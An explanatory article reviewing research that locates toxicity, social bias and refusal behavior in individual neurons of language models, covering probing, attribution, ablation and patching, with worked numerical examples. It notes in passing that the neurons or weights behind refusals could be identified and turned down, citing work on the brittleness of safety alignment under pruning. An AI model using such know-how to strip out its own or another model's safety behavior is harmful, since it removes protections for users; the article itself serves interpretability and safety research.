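# Localizing toxicity, bias and safety behavior in individual neurons of language models

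## What a neuron is and how one is tied to a behavior

Language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They learn to do this from enormous amounts of human writing, and they learn its insults and stereotypes along with its grammar. Developers therefore train most models further to avoid abusive text and refuse harmful requests. The question is whether anyone can identify a few neurons responsible for a model's refusals, insults or stereotypes. If so, an engineer might turn down the neurons behind the insults without changing anything else, but someone with worse intentions might do the same to the neurons behind the refusals.

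Papers on this question report very different quantities, from a handful of neurons to hundreds of millions of weights. Part of the disagreement is about how models work, and part arises because researchers use the word "neuron" for at least three different things.

### How an MLP layer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to the residual stream. After the last block, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary.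 The better a token's stored vector matches, the more likely the model is to predict that token next.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron in an MLP layer has access to only one token position, so it cannot compare tokens to find the word that makes a request harmful. It can only transform or strengthen a signal already in the residual stream at that position.

The MLP layer first expands the vector, in Llama-2-7B from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, and then shrinks it back. Each of the 11,008 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the layer's output as a plain sum with one term per neuron:

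output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here mᵢ is the activation of neuron i on the current token, and vᵢ is its value vector, a direction that doesn't change with the text. In GPT-2, the activation is f(kᵢ·x), where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ is a learned vector, and f is a function that keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones to almost nothing. Newer models such as Llama multiply this by a second product, wᵢ·x, so that one factor acts as a gate on the other. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the sum has the same form in these gated layers.

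In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and the first measures how strongly the model leans toward an insult as the next word. The stream starts at (1, 2), and the layer has three neurons. Neuron A has activation 3 and value vector (1, 0), so it adds (3, 0). Neuron B has activation 2 and value vector (−0.5, 1), so it adds (−1, 2). Neuron C has activation 0 on this token, so it adds nothing. The stream moves to (3, 4), and the lean toward the insult grows from 1 to 3.

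The lean could have been brought back to 1 without changing neuron A, even though A appears responsible for it. Neuron B pushed the other way, so tripling B's activation to 6 would have been enough. This would also have raised the second number, whose meaning isn't specified, from 4 to 8.

Geva and colleagues also found a way to interpret a value vector by scoring each word in the vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its stored vector and the value vector. The neuron multiplies the word's probability by e raised to the activation times the score, and the model then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. If the stored vector of the insult is (1, 0), neuron A multiplies the insult's probability before rescaling by e³, about 20, and neuron B multiplies it by e⁻¹, about 0.37. The words with the highest scores often share a theme. For one value vector in GPT-2, they included "drinks",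 "coffee" and "tea".

A neuron with a negative activation still contributes, by adding its value vector with the sign reversed. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. The comparison with brain cells is misleading here, because a neuron can contribute without firing in this sense. In three of the four models that Yang and colleagues studied, about half of all neurons have negative activations on average. Silencing such a neuron can increase toxicity if its value vector points toward toxic words, because the neuron pushes the model away from those words. It can reduce toxicity if the vector points away from toxic words.

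### Three things that papers call a neuron

In most studies of MLP layers, "neuron" means the hidden unit just described, with its activation and its value vector. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *NeST* (2026), a method for retraining selected neurons, both use the word this way.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as a single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) also treat matrix rows as neurons in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, and they warn that their "neuron" is not an activation unit. *SafeNexus* (2026) uses rows too, but only from the two matrices that expand the vector in the MLP layer. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*,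 Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a neuron as a single weight in a matrix.

Llama-2-7B shows how far apart these units are. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 in each of the 32 layers, and *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Multiplying out gives these totals, leaving aside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back:

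| Meaning of "neuron" | Weights in each | Number in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit of an MLP layer | 12,288 | 352,256 |
| Row of any weight matrix | 4,096 or 11,008 | about 1.36 million |
| Single weight | 1 | about 6.5 billion |

In this model, 0.1% of the hidden units is about 350 neurons, and the 20,000 neurons that Chen and colleagues examined are 5.7%. Wei and colleagues report that 3% of the weights are critical for safety, which is roughly 200 million weights. Because they rank weights within each matrix row, these weights can be spread across almost every neuron in the network, although they would fill nearly 16,000 hidden units if packed together. The 3% and the 5.7% therefore measure different quantities.

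Only some rows correspond to individual hidden units. In a gated layer, each hidden unit has two input rows, and setting either to zero silences only that unit, so counting rows as neurons counts the unit twice. Zeroing a row of the third MLP matrix, which shrinks the vector back, removes one of the 4,096 coordinates of the layer's output for all 11,008 hidden units at once. Attention rows don't correspond to hidden units.

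The same percentage also covers more neurons in a larger model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of Mistral-Large, a model of about 123 billion weights: 88 layers with 28,672 hidden units each, or some 2.5 million neurons. In that model, 0.1% of the neurons is about 2,500. From here on, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP layer, unless the text says otherwise.

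### Finding candidates

No one can test every combination of neurons, so researchers first score each neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores they use measure different things.

One way to tie a neuron to toxicity is to measure how well its activation alone separates toxic text from harmless text. *Whispering Experts* (2024) uses the AUROC for this, which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the activation does no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

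Sparse probing extends the idea from one neuron to several. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to k neurons. Lowering k shows how few neurons are enough to read a concept. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 11,008 contains more than a billion billion possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first selected the neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then searched among those. They probed for more than 100 properties, such as the language of a passage or the tense of a verb, in seven models of up to 6.9 billion weights.

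They also warned that any such search can find neurons for a different concept from the one intended. A probe for politicians may pick out neurons for politics in general if it is trained only on the names of politicians and other people, or neurons for people if it is trained on politicians' names and random words. Similarly, a search for toxicity that compares swearing with encyclopedia prose could find neurons for informal language. Even when a probe isolates the right concept, it shows only that the information is present in those neurons, not whether the rest of the network uses it.

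Comparing activations between two conditions is a looser search, since it needs no classifier. The conditions can be two kinds of text, or one model before and after safety training. Chen and colleagues fed the same text, generated by the model before safety training, to both versions and took the root mean square of the difference in each neuron's activation over all the generated tokens. This measure detects changes that cancel out in an average. If training raises a neuron's activation by 1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average activation stays the same, but its root mean square difference is 1. Other studies count how often a neuron is active. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) rejected such counts as a poor guide to neurons for cultural knowledge and used attribution instead.

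Attribution estimates how much each component contributed to an output, for example to the model's preference for opening its answer with a refusal. The usual tool is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one activation or weight changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the component's current value approximates how much the output would change if that value were set to zero, and a single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every component. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the value, so it is less accurate where the relationship is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Eswar and colleagues compare, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between zero and the actual value.

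A simpler kind of attribution measures, without gradients, how far a neuron's term m·v points along a direction that represents toxicity or refusal. In the invented example, that direction is the first axis, so A scores 3 and B scores −1. The score covers only what a neuron adds directly and leaves out any effect the addition has through later layers.

The most literal way to search for important neurons is to remove one and measure the effect. Zhao and colleagues define importance as the size of the change in the model's internal vector when a row or column of weights is removed. Removing a hidden unit changes its own layer's output by exactly the term the unit would have added, so its importance there is its absolute activation times the length of its value vector. In the example, this is 3 for neuron A and about 2.2 for neuron B, so B scores almost as high as A even though it was working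 against the insult. The score measures the size of a neuron's effect but not its direction, so finding out what the neuron did for the behavior requires a test on the text the model produces.

### Testing them

The usual tests all change the candidate neurons in a model and then have it generate text. Silencing sets a neuron's activation to zero. In the example, silencing A brings the final lean to 0. Damping multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1, and a factor of one half brings the final lean to 1.5. *Whispering Experts* ties the factor to the neuron's score, so a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation and one that classifies perfectly keeps none.

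Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another run. If A had activation 1 in a better-behaved version of the model, patching in that value would give a lean of 1. Patching has an advantage over setting the activation to zero, a value the neuron may seldom take, because a working network produced the patched value.

Yang and colleagues patched each neuron with a fixed value, its average activation after safety training. Chen and colleagues instead ran both models side by side and copied the activations at every token, because a refusal or a harmful answer unfolds over many tokens and testing only the next token would miss most of it.

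Any of these edits may change behavior just by disturbing the network, so careful researchers repeat the edit on randomly chosen units. Chen and colleagues and Eswar and colleagues used a stricter version, a layer-matched random control, which changes the same number of random units in each layer as the real edit. If this control has the same effect, the search has found the right layers but not the specific units within them that matter.

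### Safety training and the usual measures

Several of these methods need both a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and an instruct version of it, which has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. This further training often uses human judgments about which of two answers is better. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to imitate those judgments, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

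Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, works directly on pairs of a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer then becomes twice as probable as under the frozen copy, and the rejected one half as probable. With β at 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.63. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely,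 with more force on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

DPO suits the study of neurons because each neuron in the trained model still corresponds to the same neuron in the original. Yang and colleagues found that value vectors before and after DPO point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Chen and colleagues ensured this correspondence by using a form of training that only rescales activations.

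To find out whether an edit changed the behavior, researchers need a way to score text. Toxicity scores usually come from another model. Yang and colleagues had each model continue 1,199 prompts from a collection designed to draw out extremely toxic text, then rated the results with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. For refusals, the common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both computed it by searching answers for phrases that signal a refusal. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts gibberish from a damaged model as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues used a trained model that gives each answer a harmfulness score, and checked it against ratings by GPT-4. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of −0.77 (the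 scales run in opposite directions).

Other measures check whether the edit simply broke the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Chen and colleagues report perplexity, while Yang and colleagues report its logarithm, so Yang and colleagues' value of 1.94 for Llama-3.1-8B is a perplexity of about 7. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on standard tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, or GSM8K, which has grade-school arithmetic problems.

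An edited model can keep a low perplexity and still lose accuracy. Some edits by Eswar and colleagues raised perplexity by only two to four points but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 22 to 34 percentage points. Evaluating an edit that makes a model refuse more also requires counting the harmless requests the model now refuses.

Researchers using these tools have reached three views. The localized view is that a small, identifiable group of neurons produces each of these behaviors, so changing the group changes the behavior and little else. Yang and colleagues argue that safety training works through slight shifts in neurons across the whole network, and that the conspicuous neurons account for only a small part of the effect. Eswar and colleagues hold that many different small sets of neurons can each control a behavior, so finding one set that works does not show that it is the mechanism.

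## The case for neurons that produce toxic text

Toxicity is the easiest of these behaviors to look for in single neurons, because toxic text usually contains particular words, and anyone with a model's weights can list the words that a neuron's value vector promotes. If a few neurons promote curses and insults, and changing those neurons makes the model less toxic, the localized view is right about at least this behavior.

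### Activating neurons for harmless words

Geva and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for neurons that promote harmless words. They had found that a word becomes the model's top prediction mostly because a few strong neurons in the MLP layers raise its score, not because other neurons lower the scores of competing words. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, they took the ten neurons that contributed most to each layer's output and measured how far each one raised or lowered a given word's score. Each added point multiplies the word's probability by e, before rescaling. When a word rose to the top, the strongest push on it averaged 8.5 points. When a word lost the top place, the strongest push on it averaged 4.0 points and the average push was close to zero, so it lost its place mostly because another word's score rose above it.

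This suggested that the way to reduce toxicity was to strengthen neurons that promote non-toxic words. Geva and colleagues listed the top words of every value vector and picked ten vectors with a coherent positive theme, including words such as "safe" and "thank". The search took less than five minutes. They then held the activations of the corresponding neurons at a fairly high value, 3, while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text. Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, rated 58.5% of the continuations as toxic without the change and 30.8% with it, a relative drop of 47%. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the figure only to 46.9%.

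The ten neurons also raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3, so some of the drop in toxicity might have come from general damage to the model. A second set of ten, which Geva and colleagues chose automatically by having the Perspective API grade each vector's top words, makes that less likely. This set raised perplexity to 23.8 but left 52.7% of continuations toxic, so the choice of neurons mattered a lot.

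Changing the ten hand-picked neurons was enough to change the behavior, which makes them a sufficient set. But the experiment doesn't show that they restrain toxicity in normal use, when their activations aren't fixed at 3. It also left every neuron that promotes toxic words in place, so it provides little evidence about where the toxicity comes from.

### Neurons that promote insults

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that produce toxic text in GPT-2 medium. The model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in all.

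They first trained a probe to find the direction in the residual stream that best separated toxic comments from harmless ones. They used 561,808 comments from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all token positions and gave the result to the probe. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. That figure means less if few of the comments were toxic, because a probe that labeled every comment harmless would also score well.

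The probe's direction has the same 1,024 dimensions as a value vector, so the two can be compared directly. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, about 0.13% of the total, and got similar results with other cutoffs. Some of these vectors promote curses, and others promote insults to a person's intelligence or character, words for shame and disgrace, or sexual terms. The probe's direction also promotes curses, so its nearest neighbors would be expected to promote similar words. The more informative finding is that ordinary pretraining produced such vectors at all, and that different vectors promote recognizably different kinds of toxic language.

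An experiment by Lee and colleagues also gave a reason to look in the MLP layers. They collected 295 prompts that GPT-2 medium continues with a particular curse word, and read off the model's provisional next-word prediction after each attention and MLP layer. The layers that raised the curse word's probability most were all MLP layers.

To test the vectors, they subtracted a multiple of one of them from the residual stream at the last layer while the model generated text. They chose the multiple so that perplexity would be close to that of a DPO-trained version of the model, which let them compare the effects at similar fluency. The toxicity figures are Perspective API scores on 1,199 prompts that elicit extremely toxic text.

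| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtracting one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtracting the main direction shared by the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| DPO training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

A single vector therefore removed about a third of the measured toxicity. But subtracting a neuron's value vector differs from silencing the neuron. In the invented example from the previous section, the stream ended at (3, 4), with a lean of 3 toward the insult. Neuron A's value vector is (1, 0), so subtracting it twice would reduce the lean to 1 no matter which neurons had produced it, even on a token where A's activation was zero. The experiment shows that the value vector's direction affects toxicity, but not how much of the toxicity the neuron had contributed. The probe's direction,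 which belongs to no single neuron, worked better.

### What DPO does to these neurons

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 training pairs for DPO from Wikipedia prompts. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one was a toxic continuation produced by steering the model with their probe. Training on about 6,000 of the pairs reduced toxicity to 0.208.

The toxic neurons Lee and colleagues examined had lower activations afterward, but the training had not erased or reversed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights in the trained model, including the 128 toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

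They looked for the explanation earlier in the network. A neuron's activation depends on its learned input vector and the incoming residual stream. DPO had barely changed the input vectors either, so the stream must have changed. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, the stream had shifted by a consistent offset, away from the region where the toxic neuron fires.

Much of the offset came from the MLP layers before it. Most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved slightly in the direction *opposite* to the offset. But most neurons have small negative activations on these prompts, so they add these changes with the sign reversed. If training moves a value vector by 0.01 along some axis and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the change shifts the stream by only −0.001 along that axis. A thousand such neurons shift it by −1. Lee and colleagues suspect that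 DPO spreads small changes across many neurons because its loss discourages the model from moving far from the frozen copy.

On this account, DPO teaches the model to avoid using its ability to write toxic text but leaves that ability intact. In a test of this idea, making seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate raised the trained model's toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. This is good evidence that these neurons can produce toxic text, although Yang and colleagues later found that reducing their activation explains little of DPO's effect.

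In Lee and colleagues' account, a few neurons promote toxic words, but the training that holds them back is spread over many others, so the account is only half localized. Its evidence also comes from just one small model from 2019.

### Damping neurons in proportion to their scores

*Whispering Experts* introduces AurA, a neuron-level method with no settings to tune for each model. A team at Apple tested it on seven models with 1.5 to 40 billion weights.

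The team ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences from the Jigsaw collection through a model. For each neuron, they recorded the highest value it reached on any token of a sentence, before the function f is applied. From these values they computed the neuron's AUROC. They then multiplied the output of every neuron above 0.5 by

factor = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 is 0.3 above chance. Doubling this gives 0.6, and subtracting that from 1 gives a factor of 0.4, so the neuron keeps 40% of its output. A neuron at 0.51 keeps 98%, and neurons at or below 0.5 are unchanged. Because the factors don't depend on the text, the team could build them into the weights, so the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original.

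The graded factor solved a problem that simpler edits had. In earlier work, members of the team could make a model write about a concept by holding the neurons that detect it at suitable values, but they couldn't remove the concept by setting those neurons to zero. In MPT-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, silencing a small number of neurons reduced toxicity a little, but beyond about 2,000 neurons, toxicity and perplexity both rose. Silencing every neuron that detected toxicity better than chance wrecked the model, raising its perplexity above 1,000.

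Halving the neurons' outputs was gentler, so the team could change about 4,000 of them. With the best settings it found, toxicity fell by a factor of 2.3 and perplexity rose by 0.92. AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34, without a search for settings.

The team also halved randomly chosen neurons in MPT-7B, in five runs. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. But the random neurons weren't matched by layer, so the choice of layers might matter more than the choice of neurons.

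For the main comparison, the team had each model continue each of 5,000 sampled prompts 25 times. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, so it can't be compared with Lee and colleagues' scores. For plain silencing, the team chose the number of neurons that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping the increase in perplexity under 2 points.

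| Model | Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.380 | 6.24 |
| | AurA | 0.173 | 6.96 |
| | Silencing | 0.103 | 6.78 |
| Falcon-7B | None | 0.382 | 9.00 |
| | AurA | 0.180 | 9.52 |
| | Silencing | 0.346 | 8.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0.379 | 5.98 |
| | AurA | 0.218 | 7.96 |
| | Silencing | 0.131 | 7.92 |

AurA more than halved toxicity in Mistral and Falcon. Plain silencing did even better on Mistral and Llama but barely worked on Falcon. *Whispering Experts* notes that Mistral and Llama have gated MLP layers and Falcon doesn't, but it doesn't establish that this causes the difference. An appendix shows that the limit on perplexity allowed the team to silence 20,192 units in Mistral and 40,961 in Llama, but only 2,000 in Falcon. The comparison therefore depends partly on how many units each model could lose before its ordinary predictions got worse.

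Perplexity also didn't reflect some of the damage. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, silencing lowered Llama's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.8%, while AurA lowered it only to 46.4%. On Falcon, AurA did more damage than silencing, lowering accuracy from 38.2% to 22.7%. At least part of that drop comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match and so counts a correct answer as wrong if the model puts it in a full sentence. Counting such answers as correct reduces the drop from 15.5 points to about 9.

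The toxicity scores may be circular, because they came from a classifier trained partly on Jigsaw comments, and the search for neurons also used Jigsaw sentences. The team therefore asked people to compare continuations from the original and edited models, for 100 prompts per model. On average, the raters found AurA's continuation less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. They also found AurA's continuation less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. The raters confirmed that AurA reduces toxicity, but they also noticed a loss of quality that isn't apparent from the rise in perplexity of less than one point.

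### How local is AurA?

AurA changes many neurons, damping 23% to 30% of those examined in each model. It damped 238,786 of 1,048,465 neurons in Mistral-7B (23%) and 205,311 of 726,987 in Falcon-7B (28%).

Not all of these units are neurons in the sense used here, because the team counted every output of every matrix in the MLP layers. Each of Mistral's roughly 459,000 neurons therefore appears twice, once for each of its input rows, and AurA can damp the same neuron twice. The remaining 131,000 or so units are coordinates of the layers' outputs.

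The damping is very uneven, however. *Redefining Experts*, a 2025 critique of neuron-level methods by Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, reports that 22.97% of neurons in Mistral had an AUROC above 0.50, but only 9.46% were above 0.55. A neuron at 0.55 keeps 90% of its output, so nearly three-fifths of the neurons that AurA would damp lose a tenth or less. The strongest damping factors in the Apple team's models were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9, so no neuron was a perfect detector.

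Shaik and colleagues conclude that many of these "expert" neurons are indistinguishable from chance. This is fair for scores such as 0.51, because with 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences, a neuron unrelated to toxicity would usually score between 0.47 and 0.53. But sampling error can't explain why almost a tenth of all neurons exceed 0.55. Some of those neurons may respond to informality or sentence length instead of toxicity. Length is a particular concern because AurA uses each neuron's highest value in a sentence, and a longer sentence offers more chances for a high value.

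AurA's one-sided threshold is another limitation. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 separates toxic from harmless sentences as well as one with 0.8, but its values are lower on toxic text. AurA leaves this neuron unchanged, even though its value vector may affect toxic words just as strongly.

AurA's success is therefore compatible with a signal that is concentrated in some neurons and faintly present in many others. Plain silencing is better evidence that a small group of neurons is responsible. In Mistral, silencing 1.9% of the neurons reduced toxicity by almost three-quarters. But the same method achieved little in Falcon, where the team could silence only 0.3% of the neurons.

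### Detecting toxicity and producing it

Like a probe, AUROC shows only that a neuron responds to toxic text, not that its value vector makes toxic words more likely. Shaik and colleagues argue that AurA fails to distinguish the neurons that detect toxicity from those that generate it, and that damping the detectors harms the model's ability to process language.

A neuron can detect toxic text without helping to produce it. In the invented example, neuron B pushed against the insult. If B fires whenever a text turns abusive, it will have a high AUROC, and AurA will damp it. Halving its activation would raise the final lean toward the insult from 3 to 3.5. AurA lowers toxicity overall, so neurons like B can't dominate among those it damps, but its scores can't be used to identify and spare them.

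AurA may also work partly by making the model overlook abuse in the prompt, so that it doesn't continue in the same tone, but the results in *Whispering Experts* suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. AurA reduced Mistral's toxicity score proportionally much more on harmless prompts, which contain little abuse to overlook (from 0.283 to 0.088), than on toxic prompts (from 0.738 to 0.486).

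Shaik and colleagues proposed an alternative, EigenShift, which edits the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each word, rather than editing neurons. They split this matrix into directions, each with its own strength, and weakened the ones that the stream aligned with more before toxic words than before harmless ones. Because the edit comes after the last layer, it can't disturb earlier processing.

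They also tested AurA again, with a different measure of toxicity:

| Model | Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 9.89% | 6.26 |
| | AurA | 6.75% | 8.26 |
| | EigenShift | 4.65% | 9.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| | AurA | 3.59% | 19.30 |
| | EigenShift | 4.71% | 9.84 |
| Falcon-7B | None | 9.74% | 8.99 |
| | AurA | 2.91% | 10.29 |
| | EigenShift | 3.24% | 9.33 |

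When critics tested AurA, it reduced toxicity in all three models, but not always by as much as before. Toxicity in Mistral fell by about a third, compared with more than half in the Apple team's test, and perplexity in Llama rose to 19.30, compared with 7.96. On Mistral, EigenShift removed more toxicity than AurA but left perplexity higher. EigenShift edits the output matrix, which acts on the combined contributions of all neurons, and it achieved reductions of a similar size. A large drop in toxicity after an edit to neurons therefore doesn't establish that neurons are the only place, or the natural place, to make the edit.

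### Models that read images

Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, applied AurA's formula to models that take both images and text. They computed each neuron's AUROC from 4,326 image–text examples, half of them toxic, and damped neurons only in MLP layers that process the two kinds of input together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. The edited model refused only 0.2% of requests, so refusals don't explain the drop. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, fell from 25.1 to 23.4.

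Wang and colleagues then applied damping factors computed from text alone to the same model. On 313 test requests, this version and the previous one both gave harmful answers about 6% of the time. But 161 of the text-only version's answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 of the previous version's, and it kept only 78.7% of the original model's MM-Vet score, compared with 92.9%. Measuring only harmful answers would have missed these differences.

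The neurons that matter for toxic text evidently differ somewhat between settings, and they may not be specific to toxicity. Wang and colleagues found that the share of damped neurons was higher than is typical for text-only models. In tests with generated images, harmful answers fell from 32% to zero for requests about financial advice and from 76% to zero for those about health. Bad financial or medical advice seldom contains insults, so an edit that removes it along with abusive language is probably changing something broader than a set of neurons for toxic words.

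## The case for neurons that carry gender and other social bias

Bias is harder to locate than toxicity because a biased text may contain no offensive words. "The nurse said that she was tired" is an ordinary sentence. The bias shows only in a comparison, for instance when a model predicts "she" after "nurse" but "he" after "doctor", or gives different advice about two people who differ only in name. Searches for bias neurons therefore compare two inputs or two possible answers and look for the neurons responsible for the difference.

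### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from medical statistics to language models. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Causal mediation analysis measures these two effects separately. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron or an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) to the aspirin.

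Their worked example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

Measuring how much of this change passes through one neuron takes two more runs. For the indirect effect, the researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had in the "man" run. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21 (an invented figure), the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. For the direct effect, they use the prompt with "man" but hold the neuron at its value from the "nurse" run. This measures how much of the change reaches the output by other routes.

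Vig and colleagues applied this to 17 sentence templates and 169 professions in five versions of GPT-2. They also used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

| GPT-2 version | Weights | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 million | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.12 |
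| Small | 117 million | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 345 million | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| Large | 774 million | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| XL | 1.6 billion | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

A small GPT-2 with random weights had total effects of only 0.12 and 0.07, so the models learned the association in training. The effect on Winobias mostly grew with model size.

In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of neurons together had as much effect as patching all of them. This is weaker evidence of localization than it seems, because the "neurons" here are coordinates of the vector at the profession word's position, not hidden units of an MLP layer. They include the coordinates of the word's initial vector, before any layer has processed it. Replacing all of those turns "nurse" into "man" for the rest of the network, so these coordinates, about 8% of the total (one layer's worth out of 13), are guaranteed to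 be enough. More than half of the top 4% came from this initial vector and the first layer after it.

The table also shows that the neurons' separate effects add up to far less than their joint effect. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, though part of it follows from measuring bias as a ratio. If seven neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 7, but together they multiply the ratio by 128, an effect of 127. Either way, a neuron's individual score poorly predicts what a group of neurons will do.

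The results for attention heads are better evidence of localization than the result for neurons. One Winobias prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads they selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The sum of the heads' separate effects was also within about 11% of their joint effect in every version.

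But neither experiment separates bias from knowledge of gender. A model should expect "he" after "the man said that". The total effect of 93 combines this correct expectation with the stereotype about nurses, and a neuron that scores highly may only encode that the word "man" is masculine.

### Neurons behind a gap between two groups

In *The Devil is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the two groups as possible answers instead of naming them in the prompt. They gave BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks, sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___". They measured bias as the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, here "female" and "male". They built 193,800 such prompts from 17 templates, 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups, covering gender, age, religion, ethnicity and five other dimensions.

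Their method, integrated gap gradients, scores each MLP neuron by

score = w ∫₀¹ G′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's actual activation, G is the size of the gap as a function of that activation, and G′ is its gradient. The integral equals G(w) − G(0), the gap with the neuron working normally minus the gap with the neuron silenced. If the gap is 0.30 normally and 0.24 with the neuron silenced, the score is 0.06. Liu and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Ordinary attribution would instead find neurons that raise the probability of one answer, including neurons that raise both answers equally and so have no effect on the gap.

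In FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had retrained on text with fewer stereotypes, silencing the neurons shrank the gap for gender with negative adjectives by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. The same changes to random neurons had little effect. These results suggest that the neurons contribute to the gap, but silencing them left more than three-quarters of it.

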